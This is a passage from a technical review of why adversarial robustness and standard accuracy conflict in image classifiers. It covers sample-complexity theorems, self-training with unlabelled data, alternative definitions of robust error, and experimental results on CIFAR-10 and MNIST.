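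The square root comes from balancing ordinary mistakes against mistakes an attacker can cause. Suppose the most robust classifier's region bulges out past the Bayes border by a distance $D$. Near the tip of the bulge, label 0 is more probable than label 1 by an amount proportional to $D$. Cutting out a ball there, with a radius of about $D/2$, removes those mistakes, but it also creates new border, near which an attacker can flip correct answers. In $d$ dimensions, this adds mistakes in proportion to $\varepsilon d/D$. If $D$ were much larger than $\varepsilon d/D$, the cut would remove more mistakes than it added, and the classifier wouldn't have been the most robust one. So $D$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$. Along a smooth border, the size of the ball doesn't have to depend on $D$, and the limit improves to order $\varepsilon d$.

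An example from the previous section fits the smooth case. For Dobriban and colleagues' two normally distributed classes, with means at +1 and −1 and the rarer class making up 20% of the data, the best standard threshold is 0.693. The most robust threshold is 0.770 with a budget of 0.1 and 0.730 with a budget of 0.05, so halving the budget roughly halves the shift. The increase in standard error is smaller still, only about 0.04 percentage points above the best at a budget of 0.1, because near the border the two labels are almost equally probable and choosing the less probable one adds little error.

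The result concerns whether one classifier can come close to both the best accuracy and the best robustness. It doesn't show that the best robust error is low, and an attacker can still change the predicted class of inputs near the decision boundary, wherever that boundary lies.

The theorem of Morris and colleagues also rests on very different assumptions from those of Yang and colleagues. It requires the data to have a continuous density that is positive everywhere, and the difference between the two classes' densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the border. Both classes then occur arbitrarily close to the border, so the data are never r-separated. The theorem also doesn't cover the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because that model's robust feature takes only two values and so has no density.

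For photographs, the bound is weak even when read favourably. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions if the other properties of the data stay fixed. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and multiplying that by a perturbation budget of 8/255 gives about 96, but no two images are more than 1 apart in the l-infinity norm. Unless the rest of the constant is below about one hundredth, the bound places no limit on where the two borders can be.

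Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, in which the classifier minimises robust error on a sample. The same rates hold with high probability, but the sample must fill the space finely enough to locate the border everywhere, so its size must grow exponentially with the dimension $d$, up to about $1/\varepsilon^{3d}$. They roughly estimate the unavoidable minimum at about $1/\varepsilon^{d}$, which is ten billion examples for ten dimensions and a budget of 0.1. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, the same estimate at a budget of 8/255 is a number with more than 4,600 digits.

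## The view that training data are too few

The robust networks of Yang and colleagues withstood attack far more often on their CIFAR-10 training pictures than on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already reported this pattern in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Under attack, their network classified all the CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly but only 47% of the test pictures. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% accuracy under attack on new digits, close to its accuracy on the training set. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small. On this view, an accurate and robust classifier exists, as the theorem on separated classes allows, but 50,000 pictures are not enough to find it.

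### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Schmidt and colleagues prove that robustness can require more examples than accuracy in a model with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input with label $y$ is drawn from a $d$-dimensional normal distribution with mean $y\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, while $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner estimates $\theta$ by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results, then uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

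A single example is enough to bring the standard error down to 1% with high probability. For a robust error of 1% at an l-infinity budget ε between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, the same method succeeds with

$$n\ \ge\ c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples. (Below that range, one example is again enough.) With $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$ and a randomly drawn $\theta$, the expected robust error of any learning algorithm is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$ if

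$$n\ \le\ c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

This is almost the error of a constant classifier. The two bounds differ only by the logarithm and the unspecified constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so for a fixed budget the number of examples must grow roughly as the square root of the dimension.

Two examples illustrate the growth. Let $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, and let every coordinate of $\theta$ be 1 or −1. A classifier built from one training example has a standard error below 0.01% but a robust error of about 50%. The robust error falls to about 7% with two training examples and below 0.1% with four. Now let $d$ be 100 million and $\sigma$ be 50, which keeps $\sigma$ at half of $d^{1/4}$. One training example still gives a standard error below 0.01%, but the robust error is about 75% even with a hundred. It becomes negligible with two hundred.

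The gap arises because errors in the estimated weights do little harm without an attacker. With one example and $\sigma=5$, each weight is the true value of 1 or −1 plus noise five times as large. The noise in a new input is independent of the noise in the weights, so over 10,000 coordinates the products of the two mostly cancel, while the contributions of the true values add up. An attacker who knows the weights can push every coordinate against the sign of its weight, and the damage is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Most of that sum is noise, which cannot cancel because no term is negative.

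Better algorithms can't avoid this. For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw the coordinates of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution. Given $n$ examples, the best estimate of each coordinate has a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, which is small when $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $n$. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given only the training set, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The bound contains a logarithm because the largest of $d$ normal values is around $\sqrt{2\log d}$.

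In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker can reverse the true means of the weak features, so no amount of data removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Here the attacker can cancel only what a classifier can learn about the means from a small training set.

The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second model, in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for low standard error, and linear classifiers need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate, as in Nakkiran's first task, needs only one example to achieve both. Adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

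When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, reaching a given accuracy under attack always took many more images than reaching it without an attack. SVHN is the most informative case because it has over 600,000 training images, including its extra set. Standard accuracy levelled off there well before robust accuracy did. The theorem is therefore right that robustness takes more data for photographs, but it can't predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need, because its constants are unknown and it assumes Gaussian classes.

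### When correct examples do harm

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more readily than it explains why robust training lowers standard accuracy, because a perturbed copy of a training picture is one more correct example if the perturbation doesn't change the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding such copies can lower standard accuracy even when the labels contain no noise and the true function is among those the learner considers.

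Their example is a regression problem, so the learner predicts a number instead of a class, and the standard error is the average squared mistake on unaltered inputs. Each input has three coordinates, and the target is a weighted sum of them. Many sets of weights fit a small training set exactly, and the learner chooses the set with the smallest straight-line length.

Suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. This fixes the third weight at 1 but doesn't constrain the other two, so the learner chooses the shortest solution, (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 2, requires the first two weights to sum to 2, and the shortest solution becomes (1, 1, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

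How much this matters depends on how much each coordinate varies. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1, 10 and 1. The original weights have a standard error of $1\times2^2=4$. The new weights have a standard error of $1\times1^2+10\times1^2=11$, so adding a correct example has nearly tripled the error.

Raghunathan and colleagues give a general formula for the change. Let $v$ be the part of the error in the weights that the extra data remove, $w$ the part that remains, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of average products of the coordinates. Then

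$$\text{error before}-\text{error after}=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

In the example, $v=(1,1,0)$ and $w=(1,-1,0)$, so the two terms are 11 and −18. The first term is never negative. The second is zero if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, meaning the learner's preference for short weight vectors suits the data, but otherwise the second term can outweigh the first. The harm also disappears once the examples determine all the weights. Adding (0, 1, 0) with its correct target would give the learner the exact answer.

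*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) had already given an example in which, unlike the one above, the extra input is a small perturbation of the original. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side of a whole number. The target is the nearest whole number plus some noise, so the true function is a staircase, but a straight line fits almost all the data. Ordinary training on a few examples finds the line. Robust training has to make the function flat around each training input, and the resulting curve has large errors where there are no examples. As the training set grows to cover all the steps, robust training matches ordinary training and eventually does better.

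The training problem in this case is convex, so a poor local optimum cannot explain the result. The result also depends on the shape of the true function. When that function was a flat line instead of a staircase, robust training had the lower error at every sample size, because enforcing flatness averaged out some of the noise. With scarce data, robust training therefore increases error only when the robust function is harder to learn than a fragile one that fits nearly as well.

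### Unlabelled pictures

Collecting pictures is much cheaper than labelling them, so robust self-training also uses unlabelled pictures. It first trains a network in the ordinary way on the labelled pictures. That network then labels a large set of unlabelled ones, and a new network undergoes robust training on both sets. The assigned labels are sometimes wrong, but the first network only has to label unaltered pictures, and it is accurate on those.

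Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* why labels are partly unnecessary. The stability part of robust error, like the second term in TRADES, doesn't involve the true label, so unlabelled images can help reduce it.

In regression, unlabelled inputs also correct the learner's poor preference among solutions. The learner can use them to estimate how much each coordinate varies, and so stay close to the ordinary solution where deviating would add the most error. In the example above, it would choose weights that fit both training inputs and keep predictions as close as possible to those of (0, 0, 1). The result is about (1.82, 0.18, 1), with a standard error of 0.36, compared with 4 for ordinary training and 11 for the learner that preferred short weight vectors.

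Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this works in general for linear regression without noise:

$$L_{\text{std}}(\text{self-trained})\le L_{\text{std}}(\text{ordinary}),\qquad L_{\text{rob}}(\text{self-trained})=L_{\text{std}}(\text{self-trained})$$

Here $L$ is the squared error. The self-trained weights are at least as accurate as the ordinary ones, and their error does not increase under attack. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the true target.

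The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues had gathered in 2019 from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. The attack had twenty steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
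| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Stability only on unlabelled pictures | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With adversarial training, unlabelled pictures raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and accuracy under attack by 12.7. The labels assigned to these pictures were essential. When training rewarded only stability on the unlabelled pictures, accuracy under attack was about a point higher than with TRADES, but standard accuracy was almost a point lower.

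The theorem's guarantee of no loss in standard accuracy did not hold for these networks. Ordinary self-training on the same pictures reached 96.4%, so robustness still lowered standard accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 without unlabelled pictures. For rotations and shifts, where robust training does not reduce standard accuracy even without self-training, self-training raised standard accuracy from 95.0% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

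### Whether the cost shrinks or grows with more data

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lost less standard accuracy relative to ordinary training as the training set grew, as it should if too few examples cause the loss. They trained networks on between one fortieth of the training set and all of it, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. They extrapolate that enough data would eliminate the loss.

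This looks like the opposite of what Tsipras and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier, where adversarial training lowered standard accuracy only as the training set grew.

For CIFAR-10, the two findings can both hold, at different training-set sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that with only 100 pictures, a five-hundredth of the training set, the robust network could be slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. The robust network would then have no disadvantage at first, fall behind while ordinary training benefits more from new pictures, and later begin to catch up. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study simple models in which this happens. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, the paper proves that against a weak attacker the gap in standard error first widens and then closes in the limit of infinite data.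 Against an attacker strong enough to change the true answer, a gap remains however much data there is.

The findings do conflict on MNIST. With the full training set and a budget of 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 97.37% after adversarial training and 99.31% after ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such loss at the same level of robustness. They attribute the earlier result to a network that hadn't finished learning, and say different starting weights fixed the problem.

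A table in the appendix of Tsipras and colleagues supports that explanation. When they trained on a mixture of half altered and half unaltered MNIST digits, standard accuracy was 99.17% and robust accuracy was 89.51%, compared with a robust accuracy of 89.92% for adversarial training alone. The mixture recovered almost all of the lost standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point, so most of the MNIST loss was a shortfall in training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same mixture raised standard accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%, so the loss there is harder to attribute to a shortfall in training.

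Neither experiment can show how far the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall with more data. The self-training figures extend to 550,000 pictures, where the loss is smaller, though part of the improvement may come from the method instead of the added pictures. A loss that shrinks from 7.9 to 4.6 points could approach zero or level off at two or three. Min, Chen and Karbasi also cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that in some settings more data can widen the gap.

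### A robust classifier that takes exponentially many examples to find

Robust learning can require far more data than the square-root growth in the Gaussian model. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that for any number of training examples $n$, there is a family of two-class tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm finds a classifier with 100% standard accuracy on these tasks, but any learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

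The construction resembles those of Nakkiran and of Li and colleagues. The inputs have $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$ coordinates. All but the last are 1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them, in effect a huge lookup table. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign reveals the label. If an attacker erases it, the classifier has to rely on the lookup table, of which it has learned only the entries that occurred in training.

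For $n=50{,}000$, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the inputs have 23 coordinates and the table has $2^{22}$ entries, about 4.2 million. Each added coordinate doubles the number of entries. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the table. A classifier can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

In this view the shortage is of data, not computation or network size, but the objection to the earlier constructions still applies because the labels of photographs are not arbitrary. Prach and Lampert therefore searched CIFAR-10 for the essential ingredient, information about the label in directions along which the pictures hardly vary. They divided the pictures into 3,072 principal components, ordered from most variation to least, and trained two kinds of network on various subsets of them: an ordinary network, and a "1-Lipschitz" one whose output can never change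 by more than its input does.

The 1-Lipschitz design certifies that no perturbation of l2 length up to ε can change the answer if the score of the true class leads by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. The budget ε was 36/255 (about 0.14), well below the usual 0.5 for l2 perturbations.

| Components kept | Share of variation | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
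|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The components from 513 on contain only 2% of the variation and are almost useless for a certified classifier, yet an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy with them. This is more direct evidence of useful, fragile features than most of what Tsipras and colleagues had for deep networks. But these features are largely redundant, since removing them lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only three points (second row). CIFAR-10 is therefore much less extreme than the lookup table, where a new input's label cannot be predicted from anything else.

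Prach and Lampert also tested whether the 1-Lipschitz design was the problem. Such networks could fit the whole training set robustly, given enough training. Changing only the loss let them train one architecture to either 93.2% standard accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% standard and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture can thus fit the training data robustly and can generalize accurately, but no setting they tried gave both high standard and high certified accuracy. They concede that fitting 50,000 pictures doesn't prove a network is large enough for all pictures.

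### What more pictures have bought

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data alone by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. A plain network did about as well as a convolutional one, whose design exploits the layout of images and helps greatly in ordinary training.

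If the trend continued at five points per doubling, raising accuracy from 62% to 95% would take nearly seven doublings, or about five million pictures. The trend is unlikely to continue at that rate, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the curve for MNIST already flattens near the top.

To test the effect of more data than CIFAR-10's original 50,000 images, Prach and Lampert used a million similar images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had generated in 2023 with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains diminished for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. The best result Prach and Lampert cite is 78.1%, from Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), who also added a million generated images and designed their training carefully. If each doubling of the data had added five points, 21 times the data, or 4.4 doublings, would have given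 about 84%.

Gains from generated pictures are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view that data are too few. If a generator has learned only from CIFAR-10, its pictures add no information about the classes beyond what the original 50,000 images contain and what the generator's design contributes. An improvement would then mean that robust training on the originals had missed usable information, which is a failure of the training method. The case of Hu and colleagues is less clear, because they filtered their pictures with a model trained on 940 million images.

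For l-infinity perturbations, Prach and Lampert cite a 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, which concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take far more computation than training the large language models of the time. Scaling up known methods may therefore be an impractical way to achieve robustness, even if it works in principle. Prach and Lampert reach a similar conclusion about the simplest method, the nearest-neighbour rule. They estimate that it would take at least $10^{31}$ pictures to bring the nearest training picture within an l2 distance of about 1, based on how slowly the distance between neighbouring pictures shrinks as the training set grows.

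The choice of training images matters as well as their number. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest, a fifth of the training set, raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged.

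The hard pictures seem to contain useful features that are mostly fragile. With ordinary training, a network trained only on the 10,000 hardest pictures reached 77.60% standard accuracy, about the same as one trained on the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the hardest pictures gave 19.92% standard accuracy and a robust accuracy of 8.68%, which is worse than guessing. The easiest gave 61.63% and 39.56%.

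Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can only memorize hard pictures. In their experiments, a network trained on the 5,000 hardest pictures withstood attacks on up to 100% of them, while a network trained without them withstood attacks on none. Some of that difference comes from how the pictures were selected, since pictures that are hard for one network are likely to be hard for another. Even so, their results show that adding training pictures can improve either accuracy or robustness while reducing the other. To keep some of the benefit of the hard pictures, they propose training the network to assign lower confidence to the labels of harder pictures.

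Even with enough training data, finding a robust classifier could take too much computation. The examples can contain all the information needed to identify a good classifier while every known way of extracting it is too slow to be practical. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) constructed a distribution on which robust learning is hard for this reason, and Tsipras and colleagues note that the construction implicitly relies on the same distinction between robust and fragile features. The two obstacles also overlap because, as Prach and Lampert point out, a method that uses exponentially many examples needs exponentially much computation to process them, either in training or when it answers. These results describe worst cases, and nobody has shown that photographs are among them.

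## The view that the usual definition of robustness is at fault

The usual definition of robust error counts any answer that differs from the original input's label as a mistake, even when the alteration has changed the input's true class. Some researchers think this definition causes part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, illustrate the problem with a distribution of only two inputs, equally common and at most ε apart, one labelled +1 and the other −1. A perfectly correct classifier has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always replace one input with the other, whose correct label is different. A constant classifier has a robust error of only 50%. Suggala and colleagues call the resulting trade-off an illusion. The striped example has the same structure, since every input is within reach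 of a stripe whose true label is different.

### Constant in the ball and exact in the ball

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, compares two definitions of robust error. Let $c(x)$ be the true label of $x$, and suppose that every possible input has one. The "constant-in-the-ball" error is the robust error used so far, which compares $f(x')$ with $c(x)$. The "exact-in-the-ball" error uses the true label at the altered input instead:

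$$R_{\text{exact}}(f)=\Pr[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq c(x')]$$

The true labelling always has an exact-in-the-ball error of zero, but its constant-in-the-ball error can be higher than a constant classifier's. Suppose the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, the label is 1 if the first three digits are all 1 and 0 otherwise, and the attacker may flip one digit. The attacker can change the true label when all three digits are 1, which happens an eighth of the time, and when exactly one of them is 0, which happens three eighths of the time. The true labelling therefore has a constant-in-the-ball error of 50%, while a classifier that always outputs 0 has an error of 12.5%. Gourdeau proves that the constant classifier has the lower error in every task of this form, however many digits the label depends on.

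The two definitions diverge completely when the ball covers the whole input space. A constant classifier then minimises the constant-in-the-ball error, while only the true labelling minimises the exact-in-the-ball error. If a classifier is wrong at a single possible input, the attacker can always move there, so its exact-in-the-ball error is 100%.

Either error can be larger than the other. Suppose two classes lie far apart and a classifier's border runs through the empty space between them, slightly off the true border. Its constant-in-the-ball error can be zero. But if the attacker can reach the strip between the two borders, its exact-in-the-ball error is positive, because the true label changes there and the classifier's answer doesn't.

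The exact definition also requires the true labels of altered inputs, which a data set doesn't contain. Computing the constant-in-the-ball error on a training example takes only the example's label and the classifier. Gourdeau studies the exact definition for strings of zeros and ones. Even for simple rules like the one above, the number of random examples a learner needs grows at least exponentially with the number of digits the attacker may flip. Letting the learner ask for the labels of individual points near its examples doesn't remove the exponential growth.

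A stronger kind of help makes many kinds of rule learnable. The learner proposes a classifier, and an oracle either confirms that it matches the true labelling everywhere in the ball around an example or returns a point where it doesn't. Gourdeau proves that checking a ball smaller than the attacker's isn't enough in general. People can't act as this oracle for photographs, because they label altered photographs one at a time and a ball contains too many to check.

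The exact definition isn't always the appropriate one, either. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) keep the usual definition. Under it, a Bayes classifier can have robust error, which they regard as consistent with the idea that an attacker can force even a perfect classifier into mistakes. This makes sense when the label describes the object from which the input was made. If someone tampers with the scan of a cheque for 300 dollars so that it reads 800, a system that pays 800 has made a mistake, even though it read the altered scan correctly.

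### Who decides when the label has changed

Suggala and colleagues bring in a base classifier $g$, which decides whether a perturbation has changed the label. In vision, $g$ might be a human observer. They measure standard error as usual and replace boundary error with

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}}\Big(\mathbf 1[f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)]-\mathbf 1[f(x)\neq g(x)]\Big)$$

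Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The quantity is the share of inputs on which $f$ agrees with $g$ until the attacker makes a change that leaves $g$'s answer the same.

If $g$ is the Bayes classifier and $f$ can be any classifier, every minimiser of $R_{\text{std}}+\lambda R_{\text{adv}}$ is a Bayes classifier, whatever the weight $\lambda$. Setting $f=g$ minimises both terms, because $g$ has the lowest possible standard error and there is then no input on which $f$ and $g$ differ. The result also holds when the smooth logistic loss replaces the error, provided the probability of each label always differs from one half by at least some fixed amount.

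This redefinition also removes the trade-off from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. Shifting the weak features in that model changes which label is more probable for nearly every input, so these shifts no longer count as attacks when the Bayes classifier is the base. But an observer who looks only at the strong feature would see no important change, and if that observer is the base classifier, the conflict returns. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that when $g$ isn't a Bayes classifier, a small λ favours the Bayes classifier and a large one favours $g$. The redefinition removes the conflict only if the observer whose judgement matters is also as accurate as the data permit.

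They also show that the usual definition produces no trade-off when there is a margin, meaning that some Bayes classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball around practically every input. Minimising standard error plus λ times boundary error then again gives a Bayes classifier. If no Bayes classifier satisfies the condition, the minimisers are not Bayes classifiers once λ is large enough.

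That value may be too high to matter for robust error, which corresponds to λ = 1. In Frank's first example, the threshold at zero violates the margin condition but still minimises the sum for every λ up to 1. A threshold at 0.2 does better only when λ exceeds 1. Violating the margin condition therefore makes a loss of accuracy possible at λ = 1, but doesn't guarantee it.

Suggala and colleagues tested the condition on inputs from two squares 2 units apart, with labels that were right 70% of the time. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 examples. With budgets up to 1, half the gap, standard error stayed at its minimum of 30%. With larger budgets, it could rise only when λ was large.

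Redefining robustness this way doesn't make ordinary training sufficient. Suppose the class means differ in only a few coordinates and each mean has length 3, while 10,000 other coordinates contain only noise. Every coordinate has standard deviation 1. The Bayes classifier ignores the noisy coordinates and has an error rate of 0.13% on unperturbed inputs. A classifier that also gives each noisy coordinate a weight of 0.01 has an error rate of 0.22%. An attacker who shifts every noisy coordinate by 0.18 can then reverse almost all of this second classifier's answers without changing any of the Bayes classifier's. Suggala and colleagues prove a more general result, in which a classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs is within 2 percentage points of the best possible but its adversarial risk is at least 95%.

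### Digits that really become other digits

A classifier can fail by keeping its answer when the correct answer has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls an input an invariance-based adversarial example if a small perturbation has changed its true label but not the classifier's answer. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a classifier that is too insensitive to changes in its input still answers 3.

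They built such examples from 100 random MNIST test digits. For each digit, a program searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it. One version of the program limited the number of changed pixels, and another limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, under the same kinds of limit.

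Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a label different from the original. People agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Alteration | Digits that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 26 pixels changed, by program | 55% |
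| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

Under the usual definition, a person who labels every altered digit correctly would therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 79% at a budget of 0.3. The adversarially trained networks described earlier reach about 90%, so they score higher than a person who makes no mistakes.

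Tramèr and colleagues next compared several networks' predictions with people's labels for the digits that had changed class. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier of a different design.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 99% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, l2 | 99% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
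| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. The comparison at 0.3 covers only 21 digits, so one digit is worth nearly five points, but the pattern is the same in all three columns of altered digits. (Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to move a network's answer.)

A certificate does not protect against this, because even a correct proof guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, which is often the wrong behaviour. One network had a proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. Across all 100 digits the program altered at that budget, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time.

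To see whether reducing one failure increases the other, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget grew, robust accuracy steadily rose and agreement with people on the digits that had changed class fell. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on these digits than an undefended network, although changes that small don't change a digit's class. Training evidently makes networks too insensitive to changes larger than the training budget, as well as to changes within it.

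Proponents of this view argue that no single perturbation radius works when the norm doesn't match human perception. For a given picture, the nearest picture of another class may be closer than some altered version that people would still label the same way. A radius small enough to exclude the picture of another class leaves the classifier free to mislabel the altered version, but a radius that includes the picture of another class requires a robust classifier to mislabel it. For example, a perturbation of l2 length 19 can replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A distance that always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classification itself, because the nearest-neighbour rule would make no mistakes using that distance.

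These failures hardly show up in standard accuracy. All the networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and none are half-transformed. In such data, a feature can robustly predict the label without being what people mean by it. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage such features by adding small rotations and shifts during training. This increased agreement with people, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

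### A target that varies within the ball

A second objection concerns the probabilities a network learns. Suppose 90% of pictures like $x$ show cats, but only 60% of pictures like its neighbour $x'$ do. "Cat" is the right answer at both. Adversarial training nevertheless pushes the network's probability at $x'$ towards 90%, and at $x$ towards 60% when $x'$ is the training picture. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the trade-off on this. They write the usual training objective as

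$$R_{\text{Madry}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

where $B(x)$ is the ball around $x$, $p_d$ gives the true label probabilities and $p_\theta$ the network's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Even the true probabilities don't minimise this objective in general. Pang and colleagues therefore let the target change with the input:

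$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

SCORE stands for "self-consistent robust error". This error is zero when the network gives the true probabilities everywhere, so the most accurate network is also the most robust.

Nobody knows the true probabilities at altered photographs, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing KL with a true distance $D$, one that obeys the triangle inequality. The two objectives then satisfy

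$$|R_{\text{Madry}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{Madry}}+C,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)}D\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_d(y|x')\big)$$

The constant $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary inside the ball. At first, reducing the usual objective lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual objective falls below $C$, reducing it further raises the lower limit, because the network has become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example, SCORE began to rise just as the usual objective reached $C$, at about 0.12.

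Training with true distances worked badly, so Pang and colleagues used the squared difference between probabilities, for which they prove a related bound. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The first four rows are averages over five runs with a small network. The version with squared error also caps the loss. The last two rows use a larger network and a million generated images.

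| Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training, squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES, KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |
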